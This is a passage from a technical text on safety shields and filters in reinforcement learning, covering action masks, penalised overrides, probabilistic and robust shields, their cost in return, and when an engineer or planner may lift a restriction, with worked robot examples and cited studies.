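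When the filter is inside the policy, the penalty comes from a separate critic that estimates future corrections. On the two balancing tasks and an energy-management task, this did at least as well as the penalised version with the filter in the environment, but designs of this kind took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

Markgraf and colleagues found that a filter in the environment caused no convergence failures, because the learned critic's estimates always varied at least slightly across actions. But in Kushwaha and Biron's experiments on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, 4 of 10 runs never learned anything and scored between 8 and 32, while the others scored about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

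Adding the penalty with w = 0.3 fixed all four stalled runs and left the others unchanged. With w = 1, one run recovered only partially. When the critic learned from executed actions, one of the ten runs still stalled despite the penalty. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from the difference between zero stalled runs and one, but the four stalls without the penalty are hard to attribute to chance.

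The same penalty reduces the policy's dependence on the filter. When Kushwaha and Biron switched the filter off on their quadrotor tasks, the policies trained with the penalty were unsafe in an average of at most 2.1% of episodes on any task. This is very different from the masked agents in Craftax because an override gives the policy information. The policy can propose an unsafe action, lose a little reward and learn to propose something else, without the unsafe action ever being carried out. A mask prevents the policy from making the proposal at all. Engineers who expect to remove a restriction later are probably better off training with penalised overrides than with a plain mask, at least when checking proposals takes little computation.

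If the filter will stay in place at deployment, some dependence on it does no harm. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy experiences the interventions and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a policy can train this way without knowing about the filter and lose nothing in the long run. Training without a filter and adding one at the end is riskier. The textbook calls this approach simple but notes that the policy may never learn to act safely by itself, and after an override it will also meet situations that it never saw in training.

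### Targets that ignore the mask

As in offline learning, a mask on a Q-learning agent also has to apply when the program computes its targets, so that the maximum over next-state actions excludes any the mask removes.

Suppose the robot is one square from the edge square, where "left" is worth 9 and the masked "forward" still has its old value of 10. Going through the edge square is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the robot has another route worth 8.5. If the program takes the maximum over the full list of actions, it values the edge route at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and sends the robot the wrong way. Without a mask, the robot would eventually drive off the edge, and the value of 10 would drop. A mask that applies only to the robot's moves keeps that experience out of the data, leaving the same gap that offline learners face, so the error lasts and spreads to every square from which the edge looks attractive.

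Applying the mask to the learning target as well takes one line of code. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) sets the values of infeasible actions to minus infinity both when the agent chooses an action and when the program computes the target. With continuous actions, if the critic learns from executed actions, the program has to filter the next action before estimating its value.

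*Guardian* (2025) compares a standard algorithm, with a shield only on the executed actions, to its own method, which also applies the restriction to the value updates. The standard agent learned normally at first, but midway through training its value estimates diverged and its return collapsed, while the *Guardian* agent kept learning. Both agents went about equally long before their first safety violation, so an engineer who monitored only violations would have missed the collapse.

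## What shields cost in return

A shielded policy can earn less than the highest possible return for three reasons. The safety rule may forbid the best behaviour, the shield may forbid more than the rule requires, and the policy may not yet have learned the best behaviour that the shield still allows. Let J* be the highest return of any policy, J_safe the highest return of any policy that obeys the rule, J_shield the highest return possible with the shield on, and J the return of the policy in use. Then

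J* − J = (J* − J_safe) + (J_safe − J_shield) + (J_shield − J)

Suppose the parcel robot has three routes to the van. The edge route delivers on the second move, but its first move crosses a wet square where the robot slides off the dock 1% of the time. The middle route delivers on the fourth move and the back route on the sixth, both without risk. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 for delivery and −100 for a fall, the edge route has an expected return of 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.91, compared with 7.29 for the middle route and 5.90 for the back route. A rule against any risk of falling excludes the edge route and lowers the best available return by 0.62. If an overcautious shield also blocks the middle route, the best available return falls by another 1.39. If the robot is still exploring and averages only 5.0 under that shield, it loses a further 0.90 because it hasn't finished learning.

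These losses measure the distance from a perfect policy, so they don't show that the robot would be better off without a shield. The softmax robot that overrated "forward" had a return of −17.09 with no mask, and even the back route gives a much higher return.

A ban on all risk lowers expected return most when the risk is small but not zero. If the robot slides off with probability q, the edge route has an expected return of 9 − 109q, so the ban lowers the robot's return by 1.71 − 109q. Above a slip rate of about 1.6%, the ban doesn't lower return, because the best policy would avoid the edge anyway.

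### A perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Donggeon David Oh and colleagues, proves that the second loss can be zero with a filter that blocks actions only when safety requires it.

The proof defines safety in terms of controlled-invariant sets. A set of states is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, some action is certain to keep the system in the set. The maximal safe set, Ω*, is the largest such set that contains no failures. It corresponds to the winning region for the water tank, but consists of the environment's real states instead of an abstraction's. An action is safe if every state it could lead to next is in Ω*. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

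The policy can be trained with the filter as part of its environment. By the theorem, a policy with the highest return in this filtered environment, when run through the same filter, has the same return as the best policy that never fails. If the learned policy's filtered return is within ε of the highest possible, it is also within ε of the best safe return.

The argument compares two maximisations. Write φ(s,a) for the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a. For any estimate V of the value of the next state s′,

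max over all a of [r(s, φ(s,a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s,a) + γ E V(s′)]

On the left, s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The filter executes any safe action the policy proposes and never executes an unsafe one. So as a ranges over all actions, φ(s,a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, and the two sides are equal. An environment's optimal values are the only bounded solution of the equation that sets V(s) equal to this maximum, so the two problems have the same optimal values.

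This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the fallback action, because an optimal policy can propose the right safe action itself and never needs the fallback. A frozen policy can't change what it proposes, which is why the "stop" fallback left the greedy robot stranded at the edge.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in Ω*, that the environment doesn't change and that rewards are bounded. Algorithms that provably converge in ordinary environments converge in the filtered one too, provided they still explore enough there. The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes, so it doesn't limit the third loss. It doesn't address the first loss either, since it compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy rather than the best policy overall.

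Oh and colleagues tested filters on a car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target among four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle, also inside a wall. They trained the policies with SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five random seeds.

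Neither of the two filters was perfect. One used a learned estimate of the situation's safety. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. The simulating filter had no violations in any run. The estimating filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered SAC or CPO, an algorithm that limits the average penalty for violations.

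On Goal, both filtered agents ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC, and CPO needed far more training to reach it. On Circle, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and had the highest final return. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered car drives into the wall as it tries to go faster, so the filter prevents more wasted experience on Circle than on Goal.

This is good evidence that an approximate filter need not reduce performance much, but it doesn't measure how much reward a car gives up by obeying the rule. An episode ended as soon as the unfiltered car broke the rule, which cut off its future reward, so even that car had little to gain from ignoring the wall. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to make the filter. Its safety policy trained for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as the task policies, though one filter can serve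 many tasks if the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

### A safe set that is too small

The maximal safe set is hard to find. Exact methods don't scale beyond about six continuous dimensions, according to Oh and colleagues, whose car had 40 or 72 observations. Engineers usually settle for a smaller controlled-invariant set, which is just as safe but may reduce return.

Suppose the robot starts at rest 8 metres from the edge and has to stop at the edge to hand over its parcel. It can speed up or brake by 1 metre per second every second. From speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the maximal safe set contains every combination of speed v and distance d from the edge with v² ≤ 2d. If the filter's designers aren't sure of the brakes and assume a deceleration b below 1, the filter enforces v² ≤ 2bd instead. Delivering the parcel earns a reward of 10, discounted by γ = 0.9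 per second.

| Braking assumed by the filter | Speed limit 2 metres from the edge | Fastest delivery | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2.0 m/s | 5.7 s | 5.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 m/s | 6.9 s | 4.82 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 m/s | 8.9 s | 3.90 |

The loss is gradual here because a late parcel is still worth something. If the van left after eight seconds, the most cautious filter would lose the entire 5.51. The lost return depends on how useful the excluded states were, not on how many there were. A filter could exclude half the dock without reducing the return if the robot never needed to go there, while excluding a single square could stop the robot from reaching the van.

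In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, removing one regularisation term from the safety filter's training left it working but more restrictive than necessary, and control performance on a cart-pole task fell.

### Accepting some risk

Sometimes even the maximal safe set is too small to be useful. If every action has some tiny chance of going wrong, Ω* is empty and the theorem about perfect filters doesn't apply. A probabilistic shield tolerates small risks instead. In the version in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, by Stefan Pranger and Bettina Könighofer, the risk of an action is

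risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · ρ(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and ρ(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of failing from s′ onwards. The shield bars the action if its risk exceeds a threshold δ. With δ = 2%, the wet square on the dock becomes legal again, and the robot recovers the 0.62 that the ban on all risk had cost.

Pranger and Könighofer tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on the slippery grid with lava. Certain tiles push the agent north or south with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into lava. The threshold in effect sets a minimum distance from the lava. As a rough estimate, an agent beside the lava has a 10% risk of slipping in. With one clear row in between, it takes two slips in succession (1%), and with two clear rows it takes three (0.1%). The stricter threshold therefore requires about one more clear row.

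With either threshold, the agents reached a high reward early and rarely fell in, averaged over five runs. Tightening the threshold tenfold apparently did little harm, presumably because the grid had room for a wider detour. On a narrow path, having to avoid one more row could have blocked the route.

However, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Each action's risk is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterward, but it may not. If it takes 100 actions in a row that each have a 1% chance of failure, it fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though no action exceeds a threshold of 0.01.

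*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a power-management task. An agent that optimized only for reward failed 48% of the time. A shield that limits how much risk each action adds left that rate unchanged, even when the target failure rate was 1%, because it allowed every action the agent proposed.

### Safe or permissive

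Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fix this in general by tracking the total risk and blocking only policies that exceed the limit.

Suppose a gate sends the robot east or west with equal probability. Each side offers a safe action and a gamble that always ends in failure, and the overall probability of failure may not exceed 50%. A policy that gambles only in the east, or only in the west, fails half the time and so obeys the limit, but a policy that gambles on both sides always fails.

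The robot arrives in the east and proposes the gamble. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with the policy that gambles only in the east, even though that policy is within the limit. If the shield allows it, the same reasoning applies in the west, and the policy that gambles on both sides gets through. The shield's decision can depend only on the path the robot actually took, but whether a policy meets the limit also depends on what the robot would have done on the other path. Heck and colleagues construct a similar example with five states for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0 the conflict disappears, which is why the tank's shield could guarantee safety with minimal interference.

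A shield must therefore assume something about the paths not taken. The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have behaved as safely as possible on them. It never interferes with a policy that obeys the limit, but in the example it allows both gambles. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths. It guarantees the limit but blocks both gambles, although one of them would have been acceptable.

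A saturated shield lies in between. It guarantees the limit but can't allow any further policy without breaking that guarantee. One saturated shield for the example allows the gamble only in the east, another allows it only in the west, and others allow it in each place with some probability. They all satisfy the same safety rule, so the engineers can't use that rule to choose between them, but their returns can differ. If gambling is worth 6 more than the safe action in the east and 2 more in the west, even counting the failure, the first shield gains 3 on average and the second gains 1.

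Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add logged choices one at a time, keeping each addition if the worst policy the shield allows still obeys the limit. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a valuable one later. These are their results for an agent that optimizes only for reward in a drone-delivery task with a 20% limit.

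| Shield | Chance of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| No added risk at all | 0% | 21% |
| Limit on the risk each action adds | 24% | 100% |
| Built from logs, using the full history | 20% | 66% |
| Built from logs, using only the current state | 5% | 24% |

The shield that uses the full history uses the whole risk allowance and triples the share of actions allowed. The pessimistic shield is about as restrictive as allowing no added risk, and the optimistic one has no advantage over a limit on each action. Heck and colleagues report how many actions each shield allows, not the return. An agent that proposes the actions it expects to bring the highest return probably does get a higher return when the shield allows more actions, but the gate example shows that this isn't guaranteed.

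### Giving the policy a risk budget

The shield in the gate example has no information about what the policy would have done on the other side, but the policy could commit itself before the gate opens. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add a risk budget to the state, which starts at the permitted probability of failure. With each action, the policy also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield ensures that the average of these budgets, weighted by each state's probability, doesn't exceed the current budget, and that no state receives less than its lowest achievable risk.

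At the gate, the robot has a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the east and 0 to the west, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and then gamble only in the east. It can also do the reverse, but it can't assign 1 to both. The policy now chooses between saturated shields, learning from the reward where the risk is worth taking.

Every policy that follows these conditions stays within the permitted probability of failure, both during and after training. If the estimates of the lowest achievable risks are exact, the best such policy also has the highest return of any policy within the limit. If the estimates are slightly too high, the loss in return shrinks to zero as they improve, provided some policy is strictly safer than required. Unlike a perfect filter, this shield can therefore match the return of policies that accept some risk, but it requires a model of all the dynamics that matter for safety.

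In these experiments, the shield's drawback was mainly slower learning. In the Bridge Crossing task, the shortest route to the goal runs past lava, and one move in 25 goes in a random direction. An unshielded agent learned this route almost at once. The shielded agent had to find a longer route within a 1% risk limit, and took much more time to reach almost the same reward of 1. In the other tasks, the shield slowed learning only slightly. CPO and another method that enforces the limit through penalties did considerably worse than the shielded agent in every task.

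A budget can also cover expected cost, which suits rules that allow occasional violations. Suppose a risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe action has neither, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5. Choosing each action half the time earns 0.5 on average, while a hard shield that bars the risky action earns nothing. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a similar example to motivate a shield that needs no model. The shield learns the lowest achievable future cost of each action from experience, then mixes the policy's choice with the safest known action until the expected cost fits the budget.

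The weaker requirements also weaken the guarantees. If the learned costs are wrong by at most Δ, the total expected cost can exceed the budget by 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.05, the excess could be 10, the entire budget in several of the experiments. The proof that the shield preserves the best return applies only to deterministic environments.

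*PROSH* was tested on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each. On a running task with a speed limit, it stayed within the budget throughout and earned more reward than the three methods that learn only from their current policy's experience. On a navigation task with hazards, it came closer to staying within the budget than most of the other methods, but earned less reward than CPO. The only method that stayed within the budget on that task earned almost no reward.

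### Shields from uncertain models

The probabilities in a shield's model usually come from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put a confidence interval around each probability and compute the shield for the worst values in the intervals. The resulting safety guarantee holds with high confidence, but the shield blocks some safe actions until there is enough data to show that they are safe.

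Suppose the square on the edge route is in fact dry, so the route is worth 9. The engineers know only that a slide is possible, and they want the risk below 1%. After N trials without a slide, the upper end of the interval is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

where τ is the chance of error allowed for this interval. If the model has 1,000 transitions and the engineers want 95% confidence in all of them together, τ is 0.00005. After 100 trials, the upper end is still 10%. The shield opens the route only after 1,055 trials, and until then the robot loses 1.71 per delivery by taking the middle route.

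The engineers could instead use the observed frequencies as they are. If the robot really slides 3% of the time, they have a 54% chance of seeing no slide in 20 trials. In that case, the shield would treat the edge route as safe, though it is worth only 5.73, compared with 7.29 for the middle route.

The experiments in *Robust Shielding* follow this pattern across two versions each of a data-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the robust shields lowered the reward, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to build a shield. With more samples, the reward approached that of a shield with the true probabilities. Shields that used raw frequencies often gave higher rewards at small sample sizes but frequently broke the safety limit.

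The paper also bounds the loss of return, separating three sources: stopping the shield's calculation early, errors in the learned model, and a switch to a safe policy after T steps, which the proof uses to keep model errors from accumulating. The bound is very loose. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99, each transition has an error of 0.0001, and the policy is five percentage points safer than required, the bound allows a loss of about 83 even with every other error at zero. The largest possible difference in return between any two policies is 200, so the practical case for robust shields depends on the experiments.

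### Failures while running

A shield with a good model can still fail in operation, for example by leaving the agent with no permitted action. This can't happen with the water tank's shield while the water behaves as the abstraction allows. A probabilistic shield accepts some risk, so a slip can take the agent to a state where every action exceeds the risk threshold. If the program then masks every action, all the logits are set to the same large negative number, and a standard softmax gives each forbidden action the same probability. Pranger and Könighofer's software instead allows the actions with the lowest risk in such states.

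With continuous actions, the filter may have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the solver can fail. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a safety filter's requirements, along with fresh state estimates and corrective actions the robot can carry out. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the filter searches for a certified action near the proposed one for a fixed number of steps. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over.

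Corrective actions can also be safe but unhelpful. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares two filters for robot arms whose policies imitate human demonstrations. A control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach danger, pushed the arm off its path, often into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover and the policy couldn't recover from. The other filter slowed the arm but kept it on the policy's planned path, and task success in simulation was 51% higher. On real robots, the policies succeeded about 80% of the time with or without this second filter.

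*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) also found little reduction in task success. Its policies turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%, while task success went from 62.9% to 61.4%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The share of episodes that succeeded without a collision rose from 29% to 50%.

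A filter can make a policy less safe. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) applied a fixed filter, trained in advance, to two tasks. The average number of unsafe steps rose from 179 to 196 on one and from 167 to 186 on the other. A version that kept adapting to the policy reduced the average on both tasks.

The policy may also keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, as the greedy robot did at the edge. If the filter pushes the robot back each time instead of stopping it, the robot jerks back and forth, which engineers call chattering. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that tries to copy a forward reach into a forbidden region. The filter keeps the hand out and therefore far from its target, and this error causes the policy to reach forward again. The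 robot's whole body moved jerkily as a result, even in cases without a safety violation.

Training with the filter on doesn't necessarily fix this, because action aliasing can leave the policy with no training signal to propose milder actions. If the policy's inputs include its previous action, the paper recommends supplying the filtered action that the robot executed instead of the one the policy proposed, so that the policy has accurate information about what it just did.

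## When a restriction can be lifted

The policy on the loading dock can't remove the mask at the edge, but an engineer can by deleting a line of code. The mask therefore binds the policy completely, but it binds the planner only if something prevents or delays its removal. That depends on who may change the mask, whether they can do so during a run, and what evidence they need first.

### Whether a rule with exceptions still binds

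One view is that a commitment has to be irrevocable. If the planner can drop the mask at any moment, it will keep it only when that seems best, so it will behave as it would have without a mask. Ulysses' ropes would have been useless if the crew had untied him on request. The army that burned its boats needed irrevocability for another reason, because defenders may fight differently if they know the invader can still sail home.

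On the other view, a commitment consists of its exit conditions. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specify an agent's commitment to a goal by stating when it may drop the goal. In their basic case, it does so only once it believes that it has reached the goal or never will. Rao and Georgeff (1995) distinguish degrees of commitment. A "blindly committed" agent ignores anything that conflicts with its commitment, a "single-minded" one drops its commitment when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one also does so when its desires change.

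A single-minded planner would lift the mask if someone put the ramp back, but not because it had started giving more weight to fast deliveries. I think that is enough to call the mask a commitment, provided the planner can't reason its way to a false belief that the ramp is back.

An exception also has to be reliable enough to be worth having. Suppose the ramp is in place one day in ten, and a sensor lifts the mask when it detects the ramp. On those days, driving forward is worth 10 instead of 9, so the exception gains an average of 0.1 per delivery across all days. But if the sensor detects a ramp that isn't there, the robot drives off the edge and loses 109. The exception is a net gain only if the sensor makes this mistake on fewer than about one in a thousand days without a ramp.

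### When the planner is tempted

The planner may have the same weakness as the policy. Suppose lifting a mask for a day clears a backlog, which is worth 2 immediately, but causes wear that costs 3 to repair the next day. A planner with a present bias of β = ½ counts the repair as 1.5 and lifts the mask. It makes the same calculation every day and loses 1 each time.

A waiting period solves this without making the mask permanent. If a change takes effect the day after the planner requests it, both the benefit and the repair lie in the future. The planner therefore halves both, gets ½ × (2 − 3) = −0.5, and leaves the mask in place. The drawback is a day's delay when there is a good reason to lift the mask. Waiting doesn't help a planner that is wrong about how much repair will be needed, since it will be just as wrong the next day. It would then be better to give the decision to someone with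 better information.

### Leaving a course of action early

If the planner has no such weakness and knows the true values, being able to leave a commitment can't hurt it. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) prove this for "options", which are courses of action that last many steps, such as "go to the doorway". An option consists of the states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when it ends. An agent that starts an option and can't leave it is in effect under a mask that removes every action except those the option prescribes.

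Let μ be the policy that chooses among courses of action. Q^μ(s,o) is the expected return from continuing with course o in state s until it ends and following μ afterwards. V^μ(s) is the expected return from choosing afresh in s according to μ. The interruption theorem covers an agent that breaks off o whenever

Q^μ(s,o) < V^μ(s)

and otherwise chooses as before. Its expected return is at least as high from every state, and strictly higher from any state where an interruption may lie ahead.

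The proof starts with an agent that can interrupt only its current course of action and then follows μ without interruptions. Runs that never reach an interruption are unchanged. In the others, the agent exchanges a continuation worth Q^μ for a fresh choice worth more, so the average value can't fall. Repeating the argument for each later course of action extends the result to an agent that always interrupts. The result also holds if the agent takes only some of its opportunities to interrupt.

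In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open space with controllers that each steer it to one of seven landmarks. Going all the way to each landmark takes 600 steps. With interruptions the agent cuts the corners and needs 474, while the shortest possible route takes 425. In another, two controllers move a mass from position 0 to rest at position 2, but the first always brings it to a stop at position 1. Interrupting the first controller cuts the time from over 200 steps to 121. Sutton and colleagues call this a nearly free improvement, because planning has already produced the values that the agent compares. (*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* extends the interruption method from discounted to average reward.)

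The theorem requires the true values of μ, but a learned agent has only estimates. Suppose continuing is always right, but noise gives each comparison an independent 2% chance of being wrong. An agent that compares at each of 50 steps has a 64% chance of abandoning its course at least once, while one that compares only at the start has a 2% chance of doing so. If the error is the same every time, comparing more often does no extra harm.

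The comparison must also be quick. In the landmark example, interruptions shorten the journey by 126 steps, to 474. If the comparison at each step took longer than about 0.27 of a step, the agent would arrive later than if it had never reconsidered.

Whose values the agent compares also matters. The warehouse robot that discounts by 0.7 will leave the large job for the small one as soon as it can, which is better by its own values but worse by the planner's. The theorem also doesn't apply to the army with the boats, because a Markov decision process has no opponent who reacts to whether the agent can leave.

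### A filter with an override

Even an agent with perfect judgement may want to restrict its options, because judging takes time and the world can change while the agent deliberates. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, design an agent that uses its existing plans to limit what it has to think about.

One component of the agent generates options for carrying out its plans, and another generates options for responding to changes in its surroundings. A "compatibility filter" drops any option that conflicts with an existing plan, and the agent weighs the rest. The filter resembles a mask, except that it restricts what the agent considers as well as what it does. It has to take less computation than deliberation, so it may be crude. It can be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the plan, or "clogged" and block some that don't.

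Bratman and colleagues insist that plans must not have irrevocable control over the agent, because it can't foresee everything. They therefore run a "filter override" alongside the filter, with a list of conditions that call for deliberation even when an option conflicts with the plan. If the parcel robot is committed to the middle route, the filter drops the edge route without further thought. An override condition might be that the van leaves in ten seconds. When that condition is met, the robot deliberates between the two routes, and it may well keep its plan.

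An override can err by triggering deliberation that only confirms the plan, or by failing to trigger deliberation that would have changed it. Making the override more sensitive reduces the second error and increases the first. Even deliberation that changes the plan can be a net loss if it takes so long that the agent misses something else.

Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that no override can avoid both errors completely, because it has to take less effort than deliberation, and if it predicted the outcome perfectly, deliberation would be unnecessary. He proposes that an agent reconsider whenever a conflicting prospect is valuable enough on a single dimension, one the agent can check with almost no effort. For the robot, this could be the time until the van leaves, which it can read off a clock, rather than the expected return of each route.

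In separate work on the stability of intentions, Bratman conjectures that a "two-tier" approach may suit artificial planners, though he rejects its unrestricted form for people. Roughly, the designer picks the habit of reconsidering that gives the best results overall, then judges each decision by whether it follows from that habit. An engineer who applied this to masks would measure the average return under a rule for lifting them, instead of asking whether lifting a mask was right in a particular case.

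### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that differed in how often they reconsidered their plans. They tested them in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores by reaching holes, worth various numbers of points, before they disappear. A "bold" agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a "cautious" one reconsiders after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long planning took, and measured the share of available points each agent collected.

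Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent their time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed fast and planning took little time, cautious agents did better. Boldness helped more as planning took longer. Agents that kept to their plan but reacted when their target disappeared did better than agents that carried on regardless.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the nearest hole is always ten steps away, all holes are worth the same, and a new one is available whenever the current target is gone. The table gives the number of holes reached per 100 units of time, where one step takes one unit. The third agent is bold, but it takes no time to detect that its target has vanished, and it replans only then.

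| Time to plan | Chance that the target vanishes, per unit of time | Bold | Cautious | Bold with an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.9 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1% | 8.1 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The override does best in every row, but I made that easy by letting it monitor, without penalty, the one event that matters. In a more complex environment, the cautious agent would also detect new holes closer by, and the override would miss them unless someone had added them to the list of events it monitors.

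### Bans learned from accidents

Shields that learn also need rules for what evidence should add a restriction and what should remove one. The 2022 method of Shperberg and colleagues records catastrophic actions in a table, where one accident is enough to add a ban and nothing removes it.

This worked well in their test, a grid where stepping into lava carried a penalty of 1,000 and reaching the goal a reward of 10. Without the table, the agent mostly learned to stay where it was, probably because it kept repeating the same mistakes. With the table, it converged on the best policy. Ten agents that shared a table converged on it about ten times faster than ten with separate tables.

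A permanent ban is much harder to justify when an accident is partly bad luck. On the dock's edge route, the robot slides off on 1% of trips, but the route is still worth 0.62 more than the middle one. After an average of 100 trips, the robot slides off, the table bans the route, and every later delivery loses that 0.62. One slide in 100 trips isn't good evidence that the route is worse. To save memory, Shperberg and colleagues suggest deleting entries that the agents rarely encounter. Deleting an entry would lift its ban without any new evidence that the action is safe.

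The dynamic shield of Waga and colleagues, also from 2022, can lift its own bans because the program regularly rebuilds it from all the data so far. In tests on seven tasks, with 30 runs each, it reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour on every task. In a car-racing game, the mean reward of the final policy was 622 with the shield and 376 without it. But the shield lowered the mean reward from 0.37 to 0.07 on a grid shared with another robot, and from 0.93 to 0.67 on a task about staying on a pavement. Waga and colleagues think it blocked useful exploration on these two tasks because it treated harmless actions as similar to harmful ones. Rebuilding the shield corrects such a mistake only if the data contain evidence against it, and the ban keeps the agent from collecting that evidence.

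### Turning enforcement up and down

A restriction can also be a matter of degree. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield whose strictness an operator can adjust while the system is running. The shield enforces both safety and "liveness" requirements, which means that something good must keep happening. For example, a robot may have to return to its charger repeatedly, with no fixed deadline.

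The shield changes the probabilities that a trained policy gives to its actions. Unsafe actions get zero, whatever the setting of the dial. For an action that the requirement needs, such as turning toward the charger, the shield counts how often the robot has passed up the chance since it last took it. It then adds

g × count

to the probability, where g is the enforcement setting, and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose a policy turns toward the charger only 1% of the time. With g = 0.01, the probability reaches 10% after ten missed chances. With g = 0.5, it is already 34% after the first, and 84% after ten. The shield also drops any action whose probability falls below a small threshold, so that in the end the robot has to turn. Actions that the robot may take only a limited number of times work the other way, and lose probability with each use.

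Anand and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of g and the threshold, the shielded policy's discounted return can be arbitrarily close to the original policy's. The theorem assumes that the requirement can still be met from every state, so the policy must already avoid states from which it can't be. A similar theorem holds for average reward if the robot can also get from any state to any other.

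The result for discounted return is weaker than it sounds, because an operator can keep g very low at first and raise it later, when the rewards hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the fiftieth step carries about 0.5% of the total weight. Anand and colleagues point this out, so they ran their grid experiments on average reward. A present-biased planner would also misuse control over g by always leaving the charger for later.

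They generated 383 grids, between 5×5 and 13×13 squares, and ran a robot for 100,000 steps on each. The region it had to keep visiting was far from the squares that paid a reward in 189 grids and close to them in 194. Raising g made the robot visit the region more often and lowered its average reward. Both effects were steeper when the region was far away, which is roughly what the distances imply. On a 10×10 grid, a robot that visits the region every 100 steps uses about 16 of them on the trip if the region is eight squares away, but only 4 if it is two squares away. At a similar reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often than one whose policy had simply been made more random.

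### Lifting a ban on new evidence

A robust shield is computed from the worst value in an interval around each transition probability, so it can become less restrictive during training as the intervals narrow. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, it narrows the intervals and recomputes the shield. The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest available.

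The shield bars both actions known to be dangerous and actions nobody has tried, because the worst case looks bad for both. If the agent always obeys the shield, it never tries a barred action, so the interval for that action never narrows and the restriction may never be lifted. The program therefore lets the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its moves, when it explores by picking at random from the full list of actions. About five moves in a 100-move episode are therefore unprotected. When the agent had to explore within the allowed set instead, it tended to stop trying new actions once the shield permitted one route. This lowered the reward in two of the five test tasks and made no significant difference in some of the others.

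In one of those two tasks, "gravity", the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The table gives averages over 100 runs, along with the chance that the final policy produces an unsafe episode.

| Shield in the gravity task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Re-estimated every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |
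| Re-estimated every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Re-estimated every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |

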